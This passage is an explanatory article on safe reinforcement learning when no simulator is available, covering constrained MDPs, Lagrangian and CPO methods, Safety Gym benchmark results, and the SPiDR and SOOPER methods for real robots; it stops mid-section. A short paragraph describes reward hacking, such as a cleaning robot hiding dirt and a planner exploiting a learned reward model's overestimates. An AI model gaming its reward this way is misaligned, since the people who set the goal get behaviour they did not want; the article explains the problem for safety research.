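# Safe reinforcement learning without a simulator

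## Why trial and error is dangerous outside a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical reward for the results. The program, or agent, starts with little or no information about which actions earn reward, so it tries some and shifts towards those that earned more. Researchers have used the method to beat the best human players at Go, control complicated robots and tune large language models. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which a mistake can injure someone or break something. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

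Suppose an agent learns to steer a car only from its own experience. As long as it stays on the road, its data contain no examples of what happens on the verge, so it has no reason to prefer the road. It has to drive off the road to learn to avoid doing so. This mistake loses a few points and forces a restart in a video game, but on a real street it can kill someone, and a neural network rarely learns anything from a single crash.

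*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, lists safe exploration as one of its research problems. Safe exploration means gathering the experience needed to learn without entering unsafe states, which are situations the agent must avoid, such as a car being off the road. A little prior knowledge should help. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Common exploration rules don't use such knowledge. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally picks one at random. A car that made ten decisions a second and chose randomly one per cent of the time would make an arbitrary movement about every ten seconds. Other rules steer the agent towards whatever it has not yet tried. These may be worse, because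 consistently following a bad plan can do more damage than an isolated random action.

### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (for the car, its position, speed and surroundings), actions (steering, braking, accelerating), transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state. On a wet road, for example, the same turn of the wheel can have several outcomes. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, such as one point per metre of road covered. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

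A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. It is usually a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

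In most real tasks, the agent isn't given the transition probabilities. A model-free method adjusts the policy, or its estimates of what each action will earn, directly from experience and never predicts the next state. A model-based method obtains or learns a model of the transitions and uses it to work out the consequences of actions before taking them. This matters for safety because a model-free car can learn what happens on the verge only by driving onto it, while a model-based car can simulate the crash instead, provided its model of the verge is accurate.

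### A budget for harm

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract a penalty from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains why this works badly, using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts, and that an agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too large. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, by Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), reports this problem in a conventional agent that collected apples on a platform with open edges. The agent learned when the penalty for falling off was 1, but not when it was 5 or 10.

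The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps harm out of the reward. It adds a cost function $c$, which charges a number for each unsafe event, and a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost under the policy, defined like $J_r(\pi)$ but with $c$ in place of $r$. The designer picks an acceptable rate of collisions, and the algorithm has to find the penalty that achieves it. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard treatment of the framework, for a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others, such as delays and losses, under set limits.

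A budget for expected collisions limits only the average. If the budget is 0.01 collisions per trip, a driver who dents one bumper every hundred trips meets it, and so does a driver who causes a hundred-car pile-up once every ten thousand trips. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) therefore places this kind of budget at the lowest of three levels of safety, with the soft limits, which encourage safe behaviour without ensuring it at each step. The second level consists of limits that hold with a stated probability, and the highest consists of hard limits, which hold at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven ways to formulate safety constraints.

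The chance that a trip contains at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps in it. A soft limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per trip therefore keeps the share of trips with any violation to one per cent or less, which still permits a hundred such trips in ten thousand. The soft limit becomes a hard one only when it is set to zero, because the number of unsafe steps is never negative and so can average zero only if violations have no chance of occurring.

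Whether a task needs a hard limit depends on what a single violation can do. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives robot joint torque and radiation therapy dose as examples, because exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware or harm the patient. Engineers often enforce hard limits with a filter outside the learning algorithm, which checks each action and replaces any that would break the limit.

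### Safety while learning and safety in use

A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not limit how many violations the agent may commit before finding such a policy. Ray and colleagues note that the framework does not by itself describe how to explore within the constraints or how to measure whether an agent did. They recommend counting the cost of everything the agent did in training, in addition to testing the finished policy.

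An agent can fail often during training and rarely afterwards, or the reverse. An agent that wrecks a thousand real cars while learning may become an excellent driver. If an instructor brakes before every collision, an agent may never crash in training, then crash in its first week alone because the interventions taught it nothing. The training count includes only failures in the real environment, since wrecks inside a simulator harm nobody. Engineers care about the two counts for different reasons. Brunke and colleagues connect safety during learning with avoiding expensive hardware failures, and the safety of the final policy with certifying a machine that will work near people.

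Much of reinforcement learning theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues observe that this assumption fails after a catastrophic action. For example, a car that has been wrecked can't collect any more data.

### What a simulator and a procedural specification supply

Most successes of reinforcement learning have relied on a simulator, a hand-built program that imitates the environment. Errors in a simulator are harmless, and the agent can gather experience quickly because the program can run faster than real time and in many copies at once. A team can also test the finished policy on thousands of simulated trips, including rare and dangerous ones, before it carries any passengers.

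A procedural specification is a program that decides whether any given state or action is unsafe. It supplies the cost $c$ in the CMDP. Because it checks every step, each violation gives the agent a signal to learn from, and researchers can count violations without anyone watching. In a simulator, this program is often only a few lines long, because the simulator already stores the information it needs, such as the coordinates of a car and the kerb. Losing the simulator can therefore mean losing the specification too.

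Simulators are missing or poor for complicated environments, especially those that include people. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that the difficulty of simulating people would push training into the real world. Language models can now play people in conversation, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do it. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. On an index from 0 to 100 of how closely behaviour and ratings match those of real users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0. Four models trained specially to imitate people scored lower, between 46.9 and 67.2. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave their details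 all at once and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents also succeeded more often with them than with people.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that simulated the users changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated text environments, describes an experiment by Naous and colleagues in which assistants' measured performance fell substantially when the simulated users came from models trained on real conversations. All this work concerns evaluation, but it is fairly clear that an agent trained on such simulated customers gets little practice with angry or confused ones.

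The procedural specification fails for different reasons. Sometimes the list of dangers is too long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot helicopter with a built-in rule to climb when it gets too near the ground, which works because only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. In other tasks, everyone can recognise the danger, but no one can easily define it in terms of the machine's inputs. The agent in the apple task of Rahtz and colleagues receives camera images of 96 by 72 pixels in three colours, or 20,736 numbers at a time. A person can see immediately that the edge is close, but a programmer would have to write a rule that works this out from those numbers, even when the colours of the walls and floor change.

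Some researchers conclude that CMDPs only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function, because a badly written cost function is just as dangerous. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn a cost function from people's judgements, just as it can learn a reward function. They conjecture that a learned prohibition would carry over between tasks better than a learned goal, because "do not strike a person" applies whatever the robot is assembling. They also concede that somebody has to provide those judgements without the agent first doing the harm.

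### Learned substitutes

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) describe the hardest case, where there is no simulator and no usable reward function, and use neural networks in place of both.

A learned simulator is a network trained on recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions) to predict what follows an action. Papers also call it a dynamics model or a world model. Typically, one part compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one and the chosen action. Feeding each prediction back into the network can produce a whole imagined drive, but small errors accumulate along the way. The recordings should preferably come from people who already drive safely. Such recordings will contain few or no crashes, so the network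 must predict crashes from little or no data.

A reward model is a network trained on people's judgements to predict how good a state or behaviour is. In one common form a person watches two short clips and picks the better one. If the network gives the clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model takes the probability that the person prefers the first to be

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

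and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the person's choices. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being the favourite. The clips can come from a learned simulator, so a person can condemn a crash that never took place.

An agent can use both networks to act by model predictive control (MPC). It tries many action sequences in the learned simulator, scores each with the reward model, carries out the start of the best one, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Frequent replanning limits the effect of wrong predictions.

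Both networks can be wrong without any outward sign. The danger is greatest after a distribution shift, when a model meets situations unlike those it was trained on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that did very badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their errors. A cautious agent needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of data. More data can reduce this uncertainty, as when an agent practises at an unfamiliar junction, but can't remove randomness such as the roll of a fair die. A common estimate comes from an ensemble, several networks that start from different random settings and train separately on the task. The networks tend to disagree more where training data were scarce, so the agent can treat disagreement as a warning. The method misses errors that all the networks share.

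Another danger is reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way that the people who defined the reward did not want. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when no dirt is visible can sweep the dirt under the rug. The same problem can arise with a learned reward model, because a planner that searches for the highest predicted reward will also find behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

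### The ten cases

A team may have a simulator, a procedural specification, both, or neither. A driving simulator makes crashes harmless, but the team may have no program that recognises inconsiderate driving. In a building's cooling plant, a thermometer detects every breach of a temperature limit, but there may be no good simulator of the plant to train in.

| Case | Simulator | Procedural specification | What fills the gap |
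|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, navigation tasks for simulated robots | yes | yes | no gap |
| CoCoRL, a method for inferring constraints | yes | no | safe demonstrations |
| SPiDR and SOOPER, methods for real machines | imperfect | yes | a cautious policy |
| Cooling of commercial buildings | no | yes | logs of past operation |
| Human intervention in Atari games | no | no | a person who blocks dangerous actions |
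| ReQueST, learning from imagined behaviour | no | no | a learned simulator and a reward model |
| ReQueST in a 3D world | no | no | the same, with data from human contractors |
| DROPJ, learning to drive from preferences | no | no | a learned simulator, preferences and reasons |
| Asking a mentor | no | no | a mentor's help |
| Language-model agents | no | no | imitated tools and learned costs |

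The table sorts the cases by what the method is allowed to use, which is often less than the experimenters had. In the experiment on human intervention, Atari games stand in for the real world, and each disaster is counted as if it had really happened, though nobody can get hurt. In the driving task of Kazantzidis and colleagues, a coded score deducts a point for veering onto the grass, but only the researchers see this score, when they evaluate the result. According to Rahtz and colleagues, the first ReQueST experiments used feedback from a program instead of a person, and recordings of random exploration that could itself be unsafe.

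## Safety Gym: training with a simulator and a coded cost

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 as a shared test for agents that must respect safety limits. It is the easiest of the ten cases because the program that simulates the environment also detects every unsafe event. A robot moves around a cluttered arena in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and must complete a task without touching or entering any listed hazard.

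Point, the simplest robot, turns and drives forwards or backwards on a flat plane. Car has two wheels with separate motors and must coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must first learn to walk. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a marked spot, which then reappears elsewhere. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push, it moves a box into a marked area. The robot earns reward for getting closer as well as for arriving.

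The dangers are circular areas on the ground that the robot can enter but shouldn't, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The agent locates them through simulated lidar, a sensor that gives the direction and distance of each kind of object. A cost function returns 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for every other step. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 environments, and nine more without dangers let researchers check that an agent can learn the task. The simulator rearranges the arena at the start of each attempt, or episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe path. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode.

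In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021), one of the benchmark's designers, calls its hazards crude versions of those in robotics. He considers the benchmark useful for checking whether a learning procedure works, but useless for judging whether a particular system is safe to deploy. For example, even the best constrained algorithm won't make an AI give reliable medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and a way to test the answers.

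### Why the cost stays separate from the reward

Ray and colleagues used the benchmark to support their proposal that research on safe exploration should adopt constrained reinforcement learning, the search for the best policy within a cost budget, as its standard formalism. One of their reasons is that a fixed penalty doesn't limit the harm done during training, even if it eventually produces a careful agent. Another comes from safety engineering, where engineers identify hazardous conditions and require the system to avoid them. Such a requirement usually has a point at which it is satisfied. Once a robot is far enough from people, moving further away makes nobody safer. A budget can represent this point, whereas a penalty keeps lowering the agent's score beyond it.

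Ray and colleagues also reject two definitions of safety that other researchers use. The first depends only on the reward, for instance by requiring that it never fall below a certain level or vary too much. They object that this confuses how well the agent does its job with how much harm it does. Under the second, an agent is safe if it can always undo its actions. This works for some robots but forbids useful permanent actions, such as gluing parts together.

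Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a budget above zero for things like battery use or wear, but argue that even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. They see a budget of 25 as a setting that researchers tune to make training work, not a statement of what safety requires. Their own method, described below, has a budget of zero.

### A price that rises with the cost

The simplest way to train within a budget is to charge the agent for harm and let the algorithm adjust the charge. In the example of the car that pays for each collision, OpenAI suggests raising the fine until the car meets the accepted collision rate. The mathematical name for this fine, or price, is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and methods that use one are called Lagrangian methods. The agent tries to maximise

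$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $J_r$ is expected reward, $J_c$ is expected cost and $d$ is the budget. The algorithm runs the current policy and records its rewards and costs. It then adjusts the policy slightly towards a higher $L$ at the current price, and finally adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

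The number α sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy is under it, but it can't go below zero, because a negative weight would reward the agent for crashing. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, adjusts a penalty weight on harmful answers in the same way.

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes on every trip. Route A pays 10 and leads to a crash with probability 0.2. Route B pays 6 and never leads to a crash. The budget is an average of 0.05 crashes per trip. If the agent takes A with probability $p$, it averages $6 + 4p$ in earnings and $0.2p$ crashes per trip. Earnings rise with $p$, so the best policy is to take A as often as the budget allows, which is on a quarter of trips, for average earnings of 7 per trip.

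A Lagrangian method finds this mixture by trial and error. At price λ, route A is worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$. Let the price start at zero, let α be 6, and suppose that the agent always takes the route that is worth more. At first it takes A on every trip and exceeds the budget by 0.15, so the price rises by 0.9 each round. At 19.8, A is still worth slightly more than B. The next increase, to 20.7, lowers A's worth to 5.86, and the agent switches to B. The agent is then 0.05 under the budget, so the price falls by 0.3 a round. After three rounds the price is back at 19.8, and the agent returns to A for one round. From then on, it uses A in one round out of four. A smaller α keeps the price closer to 20, where the two routes are worth the same and the agent loses nothing by mixing them.

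The finished policy stays within its crash limit but still crashes about 500 times in 10,000 trips, taking route A on about 2,500 of them. During training, the agent crashed at four times the permitted rate for the first 23 rounds, and the penalty for crashing rose only because of those crashes.

This calculation also assumes that the algorithm knows the crash rate of 0.2 exactly, but the agent has to estimate it by driving. A hundred trips on route A produce about 20 crashes and an estimate that is typically off by 0.04. An agent that estimated the rate at 0.16 would take A on 31 per cent of trips and exceed the budget by a quarter. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes 1,600 trips and about 320 crashes.

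In longer tasks, the penalty weight can also adjust too slowly as the agent's abilities improve. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. The robot roughly kept to its cost limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost jumped before the penalty weight could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty weight prevented violations in a simpler version of the task, but could greatly reduce the agent's reward.

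### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the budget during training, including the intermediate ones. To do this, the algorithm has to predict what a new policy will cost before running it, using only data from the old policy $\pi_k$. It uses a surrogate, an estimate that stands in for the true cost:

$$J_c(\pi) \approx J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]$$

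The advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra future cost expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of letting the old policy choose. The formula averages this extra cost over the states the old policy visits and the actions the new policy would take there. A matching formula estimates the new policy's reward.

The surrogate is exact in the two-route example because each trip involves only one decision. If the old policy takes A on 10 per cent of trips, it averages 0.02 crashes per trip, and the surrogate correctly predicts 0.04 for a policy that takes A twice as often. But in a longer task, a new policy also reaches new places. A robot that starts turning left more often will encounter whatever is on the left, and the old data may contain little about it.

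CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies that choose actions much as the old one does. It keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, below a small number δ. Within this region, it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. This amounts to calculating a new penalty weight on cost from scratch at every update, while a Lagrangian method keeps adjusting the old one.

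Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far an update can exceed the budget:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to expected future cost in any single state. The bound is loose. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the fraction is about 1,400ε, but even a robot that did something unsafe at every step would have a total discounted cost of only 100. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.07. If the new policy adds a full unit of expected cost in even one state, the bound is at least fourteen times the worst possible result.

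The practical algorithm weakens the guarantee further, because the proof assumes that each update solves the problem exactly. This takes too much computation for a network with thousands of weights, so CPO treats the reward and cost as linear near the old policy and the divergence as quadratic. It also estimates the slopes from a limited number of episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that the bound leaves out such estimation errors and gets looser as γ approaches 1.

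Achiam and colleagues expected some bad updates and added two safeguards. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. They also trained a network to predict whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and added the predicted probability to the cost as a safety margin. In their experiments with a point robot, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO stayed close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it.

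### The results of 2019

Ray and colleagues then tested both approaches on Safety Gym. They used two standard model-free algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which limit how much the policy changes at each update. Each ran once without any information about cost and once with a Lagrangian price. The fifth agent was CPO. The results average three runs in each of the 18 environments, as percentages of the unconstrained PPO agent's figures:

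| Agent | Final reward | Final cost above the budget | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109.4 | 113.2 | 100.4 |
| CPO | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0 | 2.6 | 24.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |

The Lagrangian agents eliminated at least 97 per cent of the excess cost but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept more of the reward but eliminated only about 40 per cent of the excess. This contradicted the 2017 results, and OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better". The comparison was a little unfair to CPO, because Ray and colleagues left out the network that provided its safety margin. In the 2017 tests, that margin had made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, although CPO had come close to its limit even without the margin.

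With Doggo, the constrained agents seem to have met the cost budget mainly by making little progress on the task. The PPO-Lagrangian agent earned none of the unconstrained agent's reward, and the TRPO-Lagrangian agent earned 5 per cent. The unconstrained agents learned to walk, so the robot itself was not the obstacle. The constrained agents did better with Point, where TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57 per cent of the reward.

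Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that the scores might not show each one's best performance. Achiam's thesis describes the next step, a small change to the Lagrangian method. In the original version, the penalty weight depends only on the accumulated excess cost. The new version also uses the current excess and how fast the cost is changing. This reduced the swings in cost and made the method less sensitive to its settings.

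### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023 as an extended version of Safety Gym. It adds tasks in which simulated animals and humanoids must run without breaking a speed limit.

In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) try to reduce the lag in the penalty weight by adding a correction whenever the policy exceeds its cost budget. The correction is larger when small changes in the policy barely affect the cost, and smaller when they affect it sharply, to avoid overshooting.

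They compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks, again with a budget of 25. One of these was C-TRPO, a 2025 successor to CPO by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, which reshapes the trust region so that it contains only policies within the budget. When Point had to reach goals, CSPO earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7. PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, and C-TRPO earned 19.3 at 24.8. CPO earned 22.6 but went slightly over budget, at 26.9. CSPO was the only one of these four methods to stay within budget on all four navigation tasks. C-TRPO exceeded it on three of them, with costs between 28 and 35. On the HalfCheetah running task, though, C-TRPO earned 2,749 against CSPO's 2,008, and both kept to the budget.

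Another successor to CPO changes what the budget limits. Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, restricts the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the limit, so that a few terrible episodes can't hide behind many good ones. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds this probability using only the average cost μ and its standard deviation σ:

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}$$

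Here $C$ is the cost of an episode and $\ell$ is the limit, which must be above μ. If the limit is 25, the standard deviation is 3, and at most 5 per cent of episodes may exceed the limit, the inequality requires an average cost of about 12 or less. This is stricter than necessary for most distributions, and the extra caution lowers the agent's reward. Canary was the only method in Tangri and Calliess's tests that reliably met such a limit in all three environments.

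Wagner and colleagues set the cost budget to zero, which makes it a hard limit. This causes trouble for older methods that use a Lagrange multiplier to weight the cost, because the multiplier can never fall when no policy has a cost below zero. That would do no harm in the two-route example, since the agent would switch to B for good and the multiplier would stop rising. But in a task where every policy the agent finds has an occasional accident, the multiplier keeps rising until the reward has little effect on what the agent learns.

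A different problem with CPO is that it spends much of its time in recovery steps that ignore the reward. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with a task of two decisions. The first can lead to a second, where one option is dangerous and the other is safe and rewarding. The best policy goes on to the second decision and picks the safe option. CPO can never become more likely to reach the second decision than it was at the start, because its quickest way to reduce cost is to avoid that decision.

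Their method, SB-TRPO, asks each update for only part of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. They set this share at 75 per cent, which leaves some room to improve the reward. They tested it on the most cluttered navigation tasks and on two speed-limit tasks. These are the results for Point reaching goals:

| Method | Episodes without a violation (per cent) | Average reward | Average cost per episode |
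|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68 | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 0.1 | 17 |
| CPO | 86 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88 | −2.5 | 8.7 |

CPO and C-TRPO had the safest episodes, but their negative rewards mean the robot tended to move away from its goals. SB-TRPO made progress on its tasks but had a violation in about a third of its episodes. It did much better on easier tasks. When the Car robot had to drive in a circle, 99 per cent of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations and it earned a reward of 7.5, while CPO was equally safe but earned about 1. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding further safeguards when such an agent is deployed.

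### How many violations training still takes

Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. An agent that used exactly its full budget in every episode would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for ten times as long, so the same budget would allow 2.5 million. The number of separate accidents is smaller, since a robot can spend many steps in the same danger area. Even so, a real robot making ten decisions a second would need nearly twelve days to complete 10 million steps, and would average one unsafe step every four seconds.

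Newer methods are trained in much the same way. Belouadah and colleagues also train for 10 million steps with a budget of 25. They count a violation when the average cost over a round of 20,000 training steps exceeds the budget. On Point's Goal task, CSPO had 66 violations and PPO-Lagrangian had 112. Since each round contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, it can include 500 unsafe steps and still count as safe.

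A zero budget does not prevent accidents during training either. Wagner and colleagues train for 20 million steps. If their agent had kept to its final average cost of 18 per episode throughout training on Point's Goal task, it would have accumulated a total cost of 360,000, assuming 1,000-step episodes. The actual total was probably higher, because each update is meant to reduce the cost. They exclude safety during training from their aims and assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

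Ray and colleagues trace the problem to how these algorithms use data. PPO, TRPO and CPO learn from episodes that the current policy has just produced, then discard them and collect new ones. The agent therefore has to keep having accidents to keep learning about them. They recommend methods that store old experience or learn a model of the environment. SOOPER, a model-based method that starts from a cautious policy, has since been tested on the same benchmark.

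## SPiDR and SOOPER: learning on real machines from a cautious policy

A useful simulator can still differ from the real robot. It may omit tyre slip, make a motor too strong or leave out the delay between a command and the movement that follows. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. Because of it, a policy that stays within its cost budget in the simulator can exceed the budget on the real machine. The coded cost can still be computed there, since sensors can report a joint angle or a collision.

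Two methods from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich address this situation. SPiDR trains a cautious policy in the imperfect simulator, then runs it on the robot without further learning. SOOPER starts from such a policy and keeps learning on the robot, but returns control to the cautious policy whenever the learner's next action looks too risky.

### SPiDR: turning the simulator's uncertainty into cost

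The usual remedy for the sim-to-real gap is domain randomisation, which means training one policy in many simulators with randomly drawn physical settings, such as masses, frictions and motor strengths. The hope is that the real robot will behave like one of the simulated ones. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this doesn't ensure safety. The policy has to meet the budget only on average over the simulators, so it can be dangerous in some of them, and the real robot may not match any of them exactly.

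They prove a bound on how far the simulated cost can understate the real one:

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \le J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real results of an action, which is roughly how far the simulated results must move to match the real ones. $L$ limits how quickly the expected future cost can change with the state. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is $99L$. If $L$ is 1 and the simulator misplaces the robot by a hundredth of a unit at every step, the real cost can exceed the simulated one by up to 0.99, about the cost of one collision.

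Measuring $D$ would take data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators instead. At each training step, it passes the current state and action to several simulators with different settings. It then adds up the variances of their predictions for each component of the next state. The total, $v(s,a)$, becomes an extra cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, v(s,a)$$

The weight κ sets how cautious the policy will be. Suppose that eight simulators' predictions of a car's next position differ by at most a millimetre on a slow straight, but by up to ten centimetres in a fast turn. The fast turn then incurs a penalty even if no simulator predicts a crash, so the policy learns to slow down. An ordinary constrained method, such as a Lagrangian one, can train the policy.

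The SPiDR paper proves that the resulting policy meets the budget on the real robot if the extra cost is at least as large as the true gap requires. However, disagreement between the simulators reveals only the errors they don't share. If all of them leave out tyre slip, their predictions can match and still be wrong. To cover shared errors, the proof assumes that the real robot is close to the average simulator and that the simulators never agree completely, so a large enough κ can make up the difference. One experiment tested a shared error directly by training a simulated race car without tyre forces and then testing it in a simulator that included them. Of the four methods compared, only SPiDR stayed within the budget.

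The team then moved the trained policies to two real robots. A fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its cost rose with its kinetic energy at each collision, and leaving the arena also added to the cost. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, followed commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for every time step in which any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. The team ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

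On both robots, domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR met it in reality too. Caution also helped the car reach its goal, because the less cautious policy often overshot it. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier method for coping with inaccurate simulators, followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison is a little unfair to RAMU because it trained in a single simulator without randomisation.

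Simpler forms of caution worked less well. Training the car with a lower budget, even zero, did not keep it within the original budget on the real track, partly because the algorithm could not find a policy that met the zero budget. In a simulated test, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe either. Unlike a lower budget, which makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, SPiDR adds its extra cost mainly where the simulators disagree.

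SPiDR calls this transfer zero-shot, meaning the policy learns nothing on the real robot, but the procedure for choosing κ does use the robot. The procedure first finds weights that make the extra cost about as large as the ordinary one. Trials on the robot then start with the largest weight and lower it each time until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial is safe if the starting weight was large enough, but each later trial deliberately gives up some of the safety margin.

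### How SOOPER decides who drives

A SPiDR policy stays as cautious on the real machine as it was when training in the simulator ended. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which uses such a policy as a fallback while a second policy learns to do better. SOOPER learns a simulator from data that the real machine collects as it works.

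The true dynamics are a function that gives the next state from the current state and action, apart from some random noise. SOOPER doesn't know this function, so it keeps the set of all functions that fit the data so far:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \big\{ f : |f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{for all } s, a \big\}$$

After $n$ episodes, $\mu_n$ is the best prediction, $\sigma_n$ is the epistemic uncertainty, and $\beta_n$ sets the width of the margin. If the best prediction is that a car will be 2 metres from a tyre, with $\sigma_n = 0.1$ and $\beta_n = 2$, every plausible model predicts a distance between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. A plausible model must also stay within the margins from all earlier episodes, so the set of plausible models can never grow. In the experiments, $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of predictions from an ensemble of neural networks.

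Before each action, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action and then letting the fallback drive. The safest estimate would use the worst plausible model, but finding that model takes too much computation. SOOPER therefore follows the best prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty:

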